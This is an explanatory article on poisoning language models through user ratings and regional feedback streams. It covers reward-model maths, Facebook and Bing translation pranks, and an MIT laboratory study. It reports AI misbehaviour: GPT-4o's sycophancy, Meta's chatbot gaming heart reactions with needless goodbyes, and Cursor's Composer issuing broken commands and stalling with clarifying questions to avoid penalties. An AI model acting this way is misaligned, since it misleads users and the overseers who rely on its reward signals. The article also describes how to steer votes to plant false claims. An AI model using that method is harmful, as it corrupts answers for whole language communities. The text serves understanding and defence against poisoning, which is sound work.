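# Poisoning of AI models through feedback from particular language communities and regions

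## How does a deployed model learn from its users' ratings?

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings from their users, and some train later versions of the model on them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and choosing among the likely ones. Training on ratings changes those probabilities for everyone who uses the later version, including people who never rated anything. Ratings can therefore be used for data poisoning, which means deliberately putting misleading examples or labels in a model's training data. A person or group can submit misleading ratings in the hope that the next version will repeat a claim, insult or political story of their choosing.

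A regional feedback stream consists of the ratings, comparisons and corrections that a system collects from users of one language or country. A group that dominated such a stream might change the model's answers in that language, and possibly in others. Direct evidence that anyone has done this to a large language model is scarce. The training process that such a group would have to exploit is better documented, because several operators have published accounts of how they train models on users' reactions.

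A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Users' ratings enter later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers usually first train the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, this is a form of preference tuning, which trains a model to favour answers people rated well over those they rated badly.

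### From one thumbs-down to a changed model

Suppose a user in Qatar asks a chatbot in Arabic about a local custom, gets a wrong answer and presses the thumbs-down. The operator logs the vote with the prompt and the answer, because the vote alone would be useless for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, including the user's own messages, even if the user has opted out of having chats used for training.

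Operators then filter the data. They remove personal information and may try to remove junk and abuse, but the filters can be coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on emoji reactions. The researchers noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and tried to filter out the examples that taught the model a bias against refusing. The filter helped only marginally. They then left the data largely unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety score to correct the bias.

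After filtering, a vote can reach the model by two routes. One runs through a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to score answers, whose scores then serve to train the main model. The classic training data for a reward model are paired comparisons: a person sees answers A and B and picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry method, which Meta used for its helpfulness scores, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores predicts the choice:

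probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Suppose a hundred people compare the same two answers and seventy prefer A. The best-fitting lead for A is then about 0.85, and forty more votes for B would bring it to zero. Real reward models learn from many different comparisons at once, so the votes on one pair don't determine its scores alone, but a bloc of votes still shifts the gap between them.

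Most chat windows show one answer with a thumb beside it, and no pair to compare. For this case developers can train directly on single votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, a laboratory study of poisoning through feedback, mainly use a method with the name Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It assigns each rated answer a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

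loss = 1 − σ(β · v · (s − z))

The vote v is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen reference copy. It is zero if the probability has not changed and about 0.69 if it has doubled. The term z measures how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. After a thumbs-up, the loss shrinks as s rises, so training makes the answer more likely. A thumbs-down makes the answer less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, and the lost probability moves to other answers.

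A related method, Direct Preference Optimization, applies the same comparison with a reference copy to pairs of answers. Training widens the gap between the preferred answer's s and the rejected answer's s, with no separate reward model. These formulas fit the model to the votes and contain no term for truth, so an answer's truth affects training only to the extent that voters reward it.

Developers then evaluate the candidate model. OpenAI lists automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new model while the rest keep the old one. If the results look good, the company releases the update to everyone. An evaluation detects only the faults that someone has written a test for or that a tester happens to run into. Coding and general chat questions will not reveal that the model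 now supports the other side of a particular border dispute when it answers in one language.

### Ratings, corrections and behaviour

A thumbs-up is an explicit rating because the user knows they are judging the response. A suggested correction also supplies replacement text, so an operator that trains on corrections lets outsiders write part of its training data. Implicit signals are ordinary behaviour that the operator interprets as approval or disapproval. Han and colleagues mention whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. These signals are plentiful but ambiguous, since someone who abandons a chat may be annoyed or may have found what they needed.

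Follow-up messages carry more information than a vote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who demands a yes or no, receives a full sentence, and complains. The method runs the model over its original answer twice, once with the complaint in view and once without, and compares the probability of each word. Training then raises the probability of words that the complaint made more likely and lowers the probability of words it made less likely, without the user having to rate the answer. The method would also give weight to false complaints, so a user could in effect submit a false correction by replying that a correct answer is wrong and naming a different one.

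### OpenAI, Meta and Cursor

OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it has long used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings regularly to shape ChatGPT. The GPT-4o update completed on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on these ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as seeking human approval through flattering or agreeable answers that look preferable without being better. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

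In an early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It added that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. The company gave no figure for how much of the problem these votes caused.

The checks failed for reasons that also apply to poisoning. The automated tests looked good, but none of those that could block a release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user data was positive. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users reward. Poisoning by an organised group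 would be similarly hard to detect if its members' ratings appeared in both the training data and the A/B test.

The rollout had begun on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying". The fault showed in everyday conversation, which helps to explain why OpenAI responded so quickly. Nobody had attacked the model, so this is evidence that ordinary, honest votes can change a deployed model's behaviour in ways its owner did not intend.

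Meta has published numbers that OpenAI's account lacks. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold on an answer to attach a heart, or "Love Reaction", and did so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues built a set of one million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would receive one. They then trained versions of the chatbot using this model's score combined with scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested each version live on at least a million prompts.

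| Weight on hearts | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column lists what went wrong. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave one when they end a pleasant chat. The heavily weighted version began saying goodbye for no reason, in some conversations at every turn. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score through a surface feature that correlates with the reward, without providing the quality the reward was supposed to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

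The chatbot learned to say goodbye from an accidental link between a phrase and users' reactions. It is reasonable to suspect that a deliberate link would work too, though Meta did not test that. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. This matters more here than the farewells, because an operator cannot expect such a model to give a low score to a false claim that users have rewarded.

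Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has shortened the cycle from months to about five hours. Its model Composer, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as specialised for software engineering, writes and edits code on a user's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company gathers billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs its test suites and releases the result. The signals are largely implicit, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In an A/B test, the measure of edits staying in the code rose by 2.28% and that of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

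Cursor encountered reward hacking while training its model, Composer. At first it discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

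Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each hack amounts to a bug report. This is persuasive as long as the users want working code. It gives no protection against users who want the model to get worse or to favour a falsehood, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for anyone to read the feedback. Cursor says that its signal is noisy and that it needs large batches to make progress, which should limit any one person's influence. But the company is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. Each would learn from fewer users, so a small group would have more influence.

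### Feedback from Arabic and Ugandan-language users

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and acknowledged that one default personality cannot suit every culture. Other developers have built their feedback systems around a particular language community from the start.

Fanar is an Arabic-centred family of models from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes a test site for the first version, where people compared answers and marked them "like", "dislike" or "great". A dislike brought up a menu of eight reasons, including factual error, grammatical error and cultural misalignment. Between 40 and 250 annotators, most of them Arabic speakers, took part at different stages and contributed up to 10,000 prompts a day. More than 90%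 of the prompts were in Arabic. Testers disliked about 13% of the answers from the model the institute had trained from scratch, mostly for factual errors.

Dislikes on this site affected the model indirectly. The developers took prompts whose answers had drawn dislikes, generated new answers, and had two other language models score them out of ten. The preferred answer needed an average score of at least eight, and the rejected answer had to score between two and six. In a check on about 700 disliked prompts, one of these automated judges agreed with human annotators around 87% of the time. But for delicate cultural questions, which a national or sectarian campaign would most want to influence, the team used users' annotations to decide which answer was better.

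The second version uses feedback from a wider public. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted dislikes from the logs of the running service and paired each bad answer with an improved one from their own system. They combined these pairs with public and synthetic data in a preference set of 280,000 pairs. They also sorted the answers users flagged into themes, wrote prompt templates for each theme, and generated well-aligned and misaligned answers for training. The material covers religious traditions and political and regional sensitivities.

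Users influence which subjects the developers revise, but the developers' system writes the replacement answers, so mass flagging could put a subject on the list without determining the new text. But one theme can yield many synthetic examples, so a campaign that persuaded the developers that a true answer was culturally offensive would lead to many examples based on that complaint. The first version's core group of about 130 regular testers was also small enough for the developers to know, unlike the users of a public app.

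In Uganda, Sunbird AI built the Sunflower models to cover most of the country's roughly 40 languages. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) used preference tuning to reduce invented facts and endless repetition. In one training pair, about the title of the king of Buganda, the preferred answer gives "Kabaka" and the rejected answer gives "Mwami". If someone swapped the two labels, the same procedure would train the model towards the wrong title.

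Volunteers who spoke many of the languages tested Sunflower in person and through an online campaign, #breakthesystem, which invited the public to find bad translations. This approach suits languages for which almost no other test data exist. Sunbird's staff turned the reported faults into additional training examples, whereas Cursor has built an automatic link between feedback and training. Sunbird's approach depends on staff, or people they trust, being able to judge a complaint in each language.

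### What an attacker controls

Hillel and colleagues define an attacker with no special access, who can only choose prompts and vote on the answers. The model writes the answers, and the operator runs the training code and supplies the rest of the data. The attacker cannot reward a false claim that the model never makes, so they write a prompt that leads the model to produce the claim some of the time and an acceptable answer the rest of the time, and then approve only the false claim. Training has the most effect when the claim appears only some of the time, because a claim that always appears can hardly become more likely. In laboratory tests on open models far smaller than today's leading ones, this was enough to plant false facts that surfaced in answers to ordinary questions.

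An organised group can also increase the number of accounts it uses. It can recruit real people to rate, report or vote on something together, usually after a call to do so elsewhere, which is known as brigading. Or it can create Sybil accounts, which look independent but are controlled by one person or group. With either method, the attacker does not learn how the operator filters the votes, how much weight they carry beside other rewards, or when the next training run begins, and so has to judge success from the released model. If the operator accepts written corrections, the limit on text no longer applies and the attack becomes simpler.

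The difficulty of an attack depends on what the group wants. To spread a false claim about a person or an event, the group must first get the model to produce it. The same is true of a national narrative, such as the claim that a disputed province has always belonged to one side, but here the group may need only to favour one of several accounts that the model already gives. A slur has to get past safety training and, in Fanar's case, a separate filter that checks answers before users see them. Making the model serve a rival group worse may be the easiest attack to attempt, because it needs no special prompt. Members could ask ordinary questions in the rivals' dialect and reject good answers, and training on single votes would make those answers less likely. No published experiment on the systems described here tests this attack, so its feasibility is an inference from the training method.

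Poisoning a model differs from manipulating one's own chat. A user who coaxes a chatbot into writing a slur changes the text of one conversation but not the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A memory feature may carry the effect into that user's later chats, but not into anyone else's. The coaxed answer can contribute to poisoning if the user rates it favorably and the operator trains on that rating.

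Poisoning is harder to distinguish from honest mass disapproval. If thousands of Moroccans reject an answer because it gets a Moroccan custom wrong, the feedback system is working as intended, even if the votes arrive suddenly and the voters are angry. Poisoning requires an intent to mislead, either about the answer or about who is voting. Some cases fall between the two, such as when people answer a call to vote and sincerely believe the national story they are defending. Each of their votes is honest, but together the votes no longer represent the people who use the language, and they can look identical to a hired crowd's votes in the operator's log.

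## Have organised groups changed a system through one language's feedback?

Yes, although the clearest cases involve translated buttons and messages rather than chatbots. In 2010 members of a Turkish web forum voted obscenities into the Turkish version of Facebook, and pranksters later did much the same in Spanish and French.

Other incidents often cited as poisoning have weaker evidence behind them. In 2016, Bing's translator rendered "Daesh", the Arabic acronym for Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia", and a Microsoft executive suspected that users had caused the error. Google Translate turned "Russian Federation" into "Mordor" the same year, and in 2019 it turned "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong. Google attributed both errors to automatic processing, while others suspected sabotage. National campaigns have also changed star ratings in app and game stores, but those votes change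 a published score rather than a model.

### Facebook in Turkish, Spanish and French

Facebook relied on its users to translate its interface. As Facebook's *Names in translation and social language modeling* explains, a user who clicked on a phrase while browsing could see the original wording, vote on translations that other users had suggested, or add a new one. Users had contributed more than four million translated phrases in over 90 languages. The software checked that new translations used the agreed word for recurring terms such as "friends", and it adjusted word endings in languages such as Turkish. However, an insult could pass these checks if it was grammatical and used the agreed terms.

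According to Softpedia's *Turkish system messages poisoned with bad words* (2010), a group of pranksters realised that Facebook would automatically accept a translation once it had enough votes, and asked all members of a forum to vote for obscene ones. The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* identified the forum as İnci Sözlük. On 28 July 2010, Facebook's Turkish translation of "Like" became an obscenity. An error message meant to tell users that the recipient was offline instead read "Your message could not be sent because of your tiny penis".

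Facebook reversed the changes the same day and took the translation tool offline for several languages at about the same time. Neither report establishes whether it did so because of the Turkish votes or because other groups had begun to copy them.

The evidence that an organised group did this is strong. Rik Ferguson, an adviser at the security company Trend Micro, followed the attack as it happened and published screenshots. The pranksters had used a forum to call for votes, and the new wording was clearly not a sincere attempt at translation. The scale is less clear because the press reports don't include the number of voters or the number of votes a change required.

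The trick worked again in Spanish later that year. Gawker's *Did Facebook Just Get Hacked?* found that users of Facebook in Latin American Spanish saw "inci mınakor" instead of the link for withdrawing a like, and a crude verb for sex in the notice that a friend had commented on a photo. A Facebook group for people who had noticed the changes gained more than 2,000 members. The security researcher Cluley writes in *Happy bitchday from Facebook* that a colleague in Madrid logged in and found an English insult in place of the usual birthday reminder.

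The link between the Spanish prank and İnci Sözlük is less certain, because Gawker based it on the word "inci" in the messages and an earlier account of the Turkish prank. If it is right, Turkish speakers took over part of an interface meant for speakers of another language. The altered photo notice also contained a basic grammatical error ("ha follando") that a Spanish speaker would be unlikely to make. Facebook evidently did not stop people from voting on translations in a language they could barely write.

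The French case came in January 2011. Facebook users who wanted to report or block someone normally chose from a list of reasons, such as a fake profile. The Register's *Facebook system messages subverted by French pranksters* reported that the French list included, in bad French, the complaint that "the little brother of Dylan Zéroosiix" had insulted the user in a chat. Ordinary users had joined in by voting for the joke. The article names no forum or organiser, so it is unclear how organised the users who manipulated the votes were. Chet Wisniewski, a consultant at the security company Sophos, criticised Facebook for letting users control parts of its site without human oversight. Six months earlier, Ferguson had advised online services to check users' contributions before publishing them.

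Facebook's tool stored an approved translation for each phrase and showed it to everyone who used that language. Votes on the word for "Like" changed only that word, and Facebook could undo the damage by restoring the old text. Preference tuning adjusts weights that a model uses for all its answers, so the effects may spread further and are harder to undo.

### Bing and "Daesh"

In late August 2016, Saudi users discovered that Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for Isis, as "Saudi Arabia", and called for a boycott. *Microsoft slammed for Bing's translation of Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* (International Business Times, 2016) gives the fullest account of Microsoft's response. Mamdouh Najjar, a Microsoft vice president and its national technology officer in Saudi Arabia, apologised on Twitter. He told Huffington Post Arabi that the translator's crowdsourcing function could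 have caused the error, because Bing automatically listed a translation as the preferred one if many people, usually more than 1,000, suggested it. Najjar later wrote that the error could have had many causes and that Microsoft was still investigating.

Press reports presented Najjar's guess with increasing certainty. Business Insider's *Microsoft's Bing got in trouble* said that crowdsourcing may have been responsible. Digital Journal's *Microsoft apologises as Bing translates 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* called the cause uncertain but reported that Najjar considered crowdsourcing the probable explanation. The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'* reported, without qualification, that Najjar said crowdsourced translations had caused the error. Najjar's later message on Twitter allowed for many causes, which fits only the most cautious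 of these versions.

Microsoft's technical documents describe a more guarded system. *Better translations with user collaboration* (Wendt, 2010) explains that Microsoft's translation software let people edit a translation or vote on someone else's edit. Votes from designated, authenticated people could raise an edit's rank until the software used it in later translations. Ratings and approvals stayed private to the user or business that had submitted them. But an edit could immediately appear elsewhere as a suggestion, and Microsoft continuously retrained the translator using edits.

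*Machine Translation at Microsoft*, a set of slides by Wendt (2012), describes a rating scale on which an edit rated 5 to 10 counted as approved, 1 to 4 as unapproved, and below zero as rejected. The software first looked for a stored human translation that matched the text exactly, and ran the machine translator only if it found none. According to Microsoft's *Collaborative Translation Framework (CTF)*, a guide for website owners, the site's administrators decide whether to approve a reader's suggestion.

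These documents don't mention a rule that lets 1,000 strangers replace a translation for everyone. Bing's public site may have had one, and Najjar was senior enough to know about it, but he may have been describing the system loosely. Such a rule would have given a campaign an exact number to aim for. Even without one, users' suggestions could have reached the translator through retraining, where they would have competed with web pages, manuals, government documents and dictionaries. The mistranslation could also have come from the web pages without any campaign, since some online polemics equate Saudi Arabia with Islamic State and a translator trained on them might have picked up the association.

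The case therefore counts as suspected. An insider described a plausible mechanism, but none of these accounts identifies a group, a call to action or a batch of matching suggestions.

### Google Translate, "Mordor" and Hong Kong

Google's "Mordor" error also had an obvious political slant. Balmforth (2016), in *Google Translate Makes Russia 'Mordor,' Lavrov 'Sad Little Horse'*, reported on 5 January that when translating from Ukrainian to Russian, Google Translate rendered "Russian Federation" as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also rendered "Russians" as "occupiers" and the surname of Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, as "sad little horse". Fox News' *Google Translate technical error labels Russia as evil kingdom of Mordor* reports that users had noticed the errors over the preceding weekend and that Ukrainian soldiers and activists often called Russia "Mordor".

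The error could also reach people who had not typed in the phrase themselves. MTV's *Google Translate Thought Russia Was Mordor For A Hot Sec* relays a Washington Post report that Ukrainska Pravda, a major Ukrainian news site, produced its Russian edition with Google Translate. Each mention of the Russian Federation in its articles would have appeared as "Mordor" in that edition.

Google said that Google Translate looked for patterns in hundreds of millions of documents and sometimes made mistakes. Meduza's *Spokesperson explains why Google Translate thought Russia is Tolkien's land of evil* reports the same explanation from Google's press office. Users could suggest translations at the time, but the BBC wrote in *Google translated Russia to 'Mordor' in 'automated' error* that it understood the errors had not come from these suggestions. The BBC did not name a source, but its report remains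 the most specific public evidence on whether user suggestions caused the errors.

"Mordor" and "occupiers" could plausibly have arisen automatically. If Ukrainian texts use the country's official name where their Russian counterparts use the slang, a system that learns from pairs of texts will link the two. "Sad little horse" is harder to explain this way, unless a joke about Lavrov had spread widely enough to enter the data.

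The Hong Kong error appeared during mass protests against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Mothership's *Google translation of "So sad to see Hong Kong become China* (2019) showed that Google Translate turned "So sad to see Hong Kong become China" into a Chinese sentence that began "So happy". "Upset to see" produced the same reversal, but some other expressions of regret kept their sentiment. The site left open whether the cause was a glitch or deliberate manipulation.

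Journalists at the news agency AFP reproduced the error on the morning of 14 June 2019, and also got it with some other combinations of countries or territories (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). This makes an automatic cause more likely, because people trying to change a sentence about Hong Kong would have had little reason to submit suggestions about other places. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model trained on many suggestions about Hong Kong might have applied the same pattern elsewhere.

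Linguists and readers commenting on Language Log's *Google Translate sabotage* (2019) discussed how the mistranslation could have happened. Mark Liberman, a linguist, pointed out that common word sequences in the target language strongly influence translation systems, regardless of the source text. If Chinese writers say they are happy to see something become part of China far more often than they say they are sad, the system may choose the more common sentence over the accurate one. Another commenter gave examples of neural translators that had reversed a sentence's meaning by dropping a "not". Two others suspected users, who could submit false corrections, and one of them added that people could also plant bad translations on web pages that Google collects.

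Google's explanation does not rule out that last suggestion. A spokesman told AFP that the service used patterns from millions of existing translations and could mistake a negative for a positive, which describes how the error arose but not whether someone had planted the patterns. Planted web pages would be data poisoning, but not through feedback.

In a 2019 letter to Google's CEO, Senator Josh Hawley accused the company of possible negligence and warned that Beijing would target its services for manipulation (*Sen. Hawley Sends Letter to Google CEO Regarding Chinese Translation "Mistake"*, 2019). He noted that the mistranslation matched the Chinese government's account of the protests, but offered no evidence that anyone had submitted false suggestions.

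There was a similar dispute in August 2020, when Taiwan News (2020) found that Google Translate turned the English phrase "Down with the Communist Party" into Chinese advice to live with the party. Most of the 60 or so people who commented on the discovery blamed crowdsourced suggestions. The newspaper thought a campaign was conceivable, given estimates that China had 50,000 to 100,000 "cyber soldiers". But its own tests suggest an ordinary error. Google Translate also turned "Down with the 50-cent Party", which refers to paid pro-government commenters, into a party with 50 cents. The system may have chosen the wrong sense of "down with", which in colloquial English can also mean being happy with something.

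It is unclear how much users could influence Google's translations. When Google opened its Translate Community in 2014, it said it planned to incorporate volunteers' corrections (Weiss, *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services*, 2014). Someone replying to *How can I get more satisfactory and accepted native translation* on Google's help forum wrote that edits are reviewed but a few malicious ones get through. It is unclear whether this person had inside knowledge. Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer, told Slator in *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute* (2024) that translation had so far failed to use human feedback successfully. If users' corrections had little effect, a campaign would have struggled to reverse a sentence.

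### How to tell a campaign from a translation error

While a translation error is still appearing, outsiders can investigate its cause by changing the sentence. If the system has stored a false translation for one exact phrase, small changes should make the error disappear, but if the model has learned a faulty pattern, the error should reappear with other countries or verbs, as it did for AFP. The test is less reliable on neural translators, which can give a different answer after a trivial change even when nobody has tampered with them. Mothership found that only some wordings failed, which is consistent with either cause.

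The operator has much better evidence. Its records can show how many people suggested "happy" for "sad", when they suggested it, and whether their accounts were new or had contributed anything else. A sudden run of identical suggestions shortly before the error appeared would point to a campaign. If the error began on the day of a model update and the records contained few such suggestions, the training text would be the more likely source. Engineers could also search that text for the false pairing.

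The most direct test would be to retrain the system without the suspicious suggestions and see whether the error disappears. Only the operator can realistically do this, because it requires the original data and enough computing power to repeat the training. During the Hong Kong incident, Google official Danny Sullivan told users that the company was looking into why the translation had appeared, according to VICE's *Hong Kong's Social Media Users Are Calling Google Out*. Google's statement to AFP included no such records or test results.

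A public call to take part is the only strong evidence of organisation that outsiders can find. Such a call distinguishes the Turkish Facebook case from the Bing and Google cases. The absence of a call is weaker evidence that no group organised, because a group could plan in a private chat or use Sybil accounts instead of recruiting people.

### National campaigns in app and game stores

Star ratings offer better evidence of how quickly people from one country can organise. In May 2020, large numbers of people in India gave TikTok one-star ratings on Google's app store because of a quarrel between fans of YouTube and TikTok creators, along with anger over a TikTok video that appeared to make light of acid attacks. The app's average fell from about 4.5 stars to below 2 within days. Google removed millions of the ratings as spam, and the average recovered.

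The Taiwanese horror game *Devotion* went on sale on the Steam store on 19 February 2019. Within days Chinese players found artwork in it that mocked China's president, Xi Jinping, by likening him to Winnie-the-Pooh. They posted many negative reviews, which lowered the game's previously very favourable score. The studio, Red Candle Games, apologised and replaced the artwork, but withdrew the game from Steam less than a week after its release.

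Google treated the Indian ratings as abuse and deleted them. The makers of the Taiwanese game gave in, but the pressure on them went well beyond the reviews, since the game also disappeared from discussion on Chinese social media. Many participants in both campaigns were probably real people who were sincerely angry, though more about a video or a hidden insult than about the quality of the app or game. An AI developer that received such ratings could not dismiss them as fake, but a model trained on them would learn about a political quarrel rather than about which answers are good.

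Groups also misuse tools for reporting abuse. In December 2021 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it had removed networks for brigading and for mass reporting. The brigading network, from Italy and France, had links to an anti-vaccination movement and harassed doctors, journalists and officials with floods of comments. The mass-reporting network, in Vietnam, filed false complaints against government critics in the hope that Facebook would remove them. Some targets received hundreds or thousands of complaints. The Vietnamese case comes closest to poisoning a regional feedback stream, because the network used a feedback tool to try to silence one side of a national dispute. But the network targeted particular accounts, and Meta did not claim in its announcement that the complaints had altered a model.

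### Attacks on chatbots and on the text they read

A coordinated group attacked a Microsoft chatbot, though not through ratings and not from one region. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to hold casual conversations and learn from them. Users got it to make racist and genocidal statements, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to Digital Journal. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat what a user told it to say, so they do not show that the bot had learned anything. Language Log's *AI for youth* (2016) noted that users had not treated Microsoft's Chinese and Japanese chatbots the same way, but it did not establish why.

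Governments and their supporters have a motive to influence what chatbots say. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It attracts few human readers, and many researchers suspect its operators are writing partly for AI systems. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat its claims vary widely. The network publishes web text that models may train on or find in a search, so it is evidence of intent to influence AI systems but not of an attack on ratings.

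### Recruitment, thresholds and time to correction

Recruiting enough people seems to be the easy part. İnci Sözlük already had an audience that enjoyed pranks, and the Indian and Chinese players in the store campaigns were already angry. A well-meant campaign in Bangladesh gives a better idea of the scale an organiser with official support can reach. According to The Daily Star's *7 lakh Bangla words added to Google* (2015), the country's technology ministry and a local group of Google developers held 81 events at which over 4,000 volunteers added Bangla words and phrases to Google Translate. Contributors made about 700,000 entries in 24 hours and about 1.7 million in 55 days.

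The Bangladeshi volunteers, all recruited openly, numbered roughly four times Najjar's threshold of 1,000 people for Bing. In India, Google said 20,000 people contributed more than a million Hindi translations in a year, and credited them with improving the quality of Hindi content online. An operator that blocked every sudden rise in contributions from one country would have blocked the Bangladeshi volunteers too. The size of a campaign is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, but these campaigns do show that a threshold of 1,000 people offers little protection against a determined national group.

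The table compares what the reports reveal about thresholds and repairs.

| Case | Evidence of user manipulation | Votes or suggestions needed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Turkish, 2010 | Documented | "Enough" votes, number unknown | Same day |
| Bing and "Daesh", 2016 | Suspected | About 1,000, according to Najjar | Within hours of Microsoft learning of it |
| Google and "Mordor", 2016 | Disputed | Unknown | Two or three days after users noticed |
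| Google and Hong Kong, 2019 | Disputed | Unknown | About an hour after AFP reproduced it |

An automatic threshold helps attackers because, although votes below it achieve nothing, crossing it gives them control of the whole result, even if most users of the language never voted. They can also see immediately whether they have succeeded. İnci Sözlük's members only had to reload Facebook, while a group that rates a chatbot's answers has to wait for the next version. Preference tuning also has no single number of votes at which an answer changes for everyone, because the ratings are mixed with other data and rewards.

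The known cases are the ones that somebody caught, so they probably make correction look faster than it would be for a subtler change. The times in the table mostly run from when someone noticed the error, and Digital Journal notes that nobody knew how long Bing had been giving the wrong translation. All four errors were also obvious. Users saw an obscenity on a button or an insult to their country, took screenshots and complained in large numbers. If a chatbot slightly favoured one side's account of a border dispute, users would have nothing so striking to screenshot, and those who already agreed with that account would have no reason to complain.

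Repairing a model may also take longer than repairing a translation. Facebook could restore the old phrases, whereas OpenAI needed about a day to return ChatGPT to an earlier version after a 2025 update made it sycophantic. Restoring an earlier version works only if the operator kept one from before the attack, and it discards whatever the model has learned from honest users since then.

An operator can also stop accepting translations from users. Google (2024) announced in March 2024 that it had turned off the feature that let users contribute them, saying its systems had improved enough to do without it. It did not mention abuse. Users can still rate a translation as good or poor and choose from a list of faults, but they can no longer use the old feature to supply replacement text. The change also removed a tool that some language communities valued. Slator quotes a volunteer for Fulfulde,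 a West African language, who feared that the 52,600 contributions its speakers had made by then would go to waste.

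## How many false ratings does it take to change a language model?

In a laboratory experiment at MIT, 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones changed how a small language model answered multiple-choice questions. When the same model wrote its own answers, it repeated a false fact only 16% of the time, even with 5,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000. No operator has published an equivalent figure for a deployed chatbot.

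Two measures help to compare such experiments. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data, and the poison share is the fraction of the data they make up. Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the poisoned model gives the answer the attacker wanted.

### What votes alone can do

In the MIT experiment, by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker writes prompts and votes on the answers but cannot edit them. The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B, another open model of the same size. They used UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, in place of feedback from honest users. Most of the training sets contained 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned.

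Votes have the most effect on an answer that the model gives only some of the time. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability p and a true one otherwise, and an attacker approves the false answer whenever it appears. Each approval pushes the model towards the false answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because the push shrinks as the answer becomes certain. The false answer appears in a fraction p of attempts, so the average effect of an attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it gives the false answer 1% or 99% of the time. An attempt therefore has about 25 times as much effect when the model is evenly split as it does at either of those extremes. The formula is a simplification, because real answers run to many words and can take many forms.

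The researchers' prompts produced this kind of inconsistency: Qwen wrote the false sentence about 47% of the time and Zephyr 68% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model, wrote it 43% of the time. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so they tested only the first half of the attack on it.

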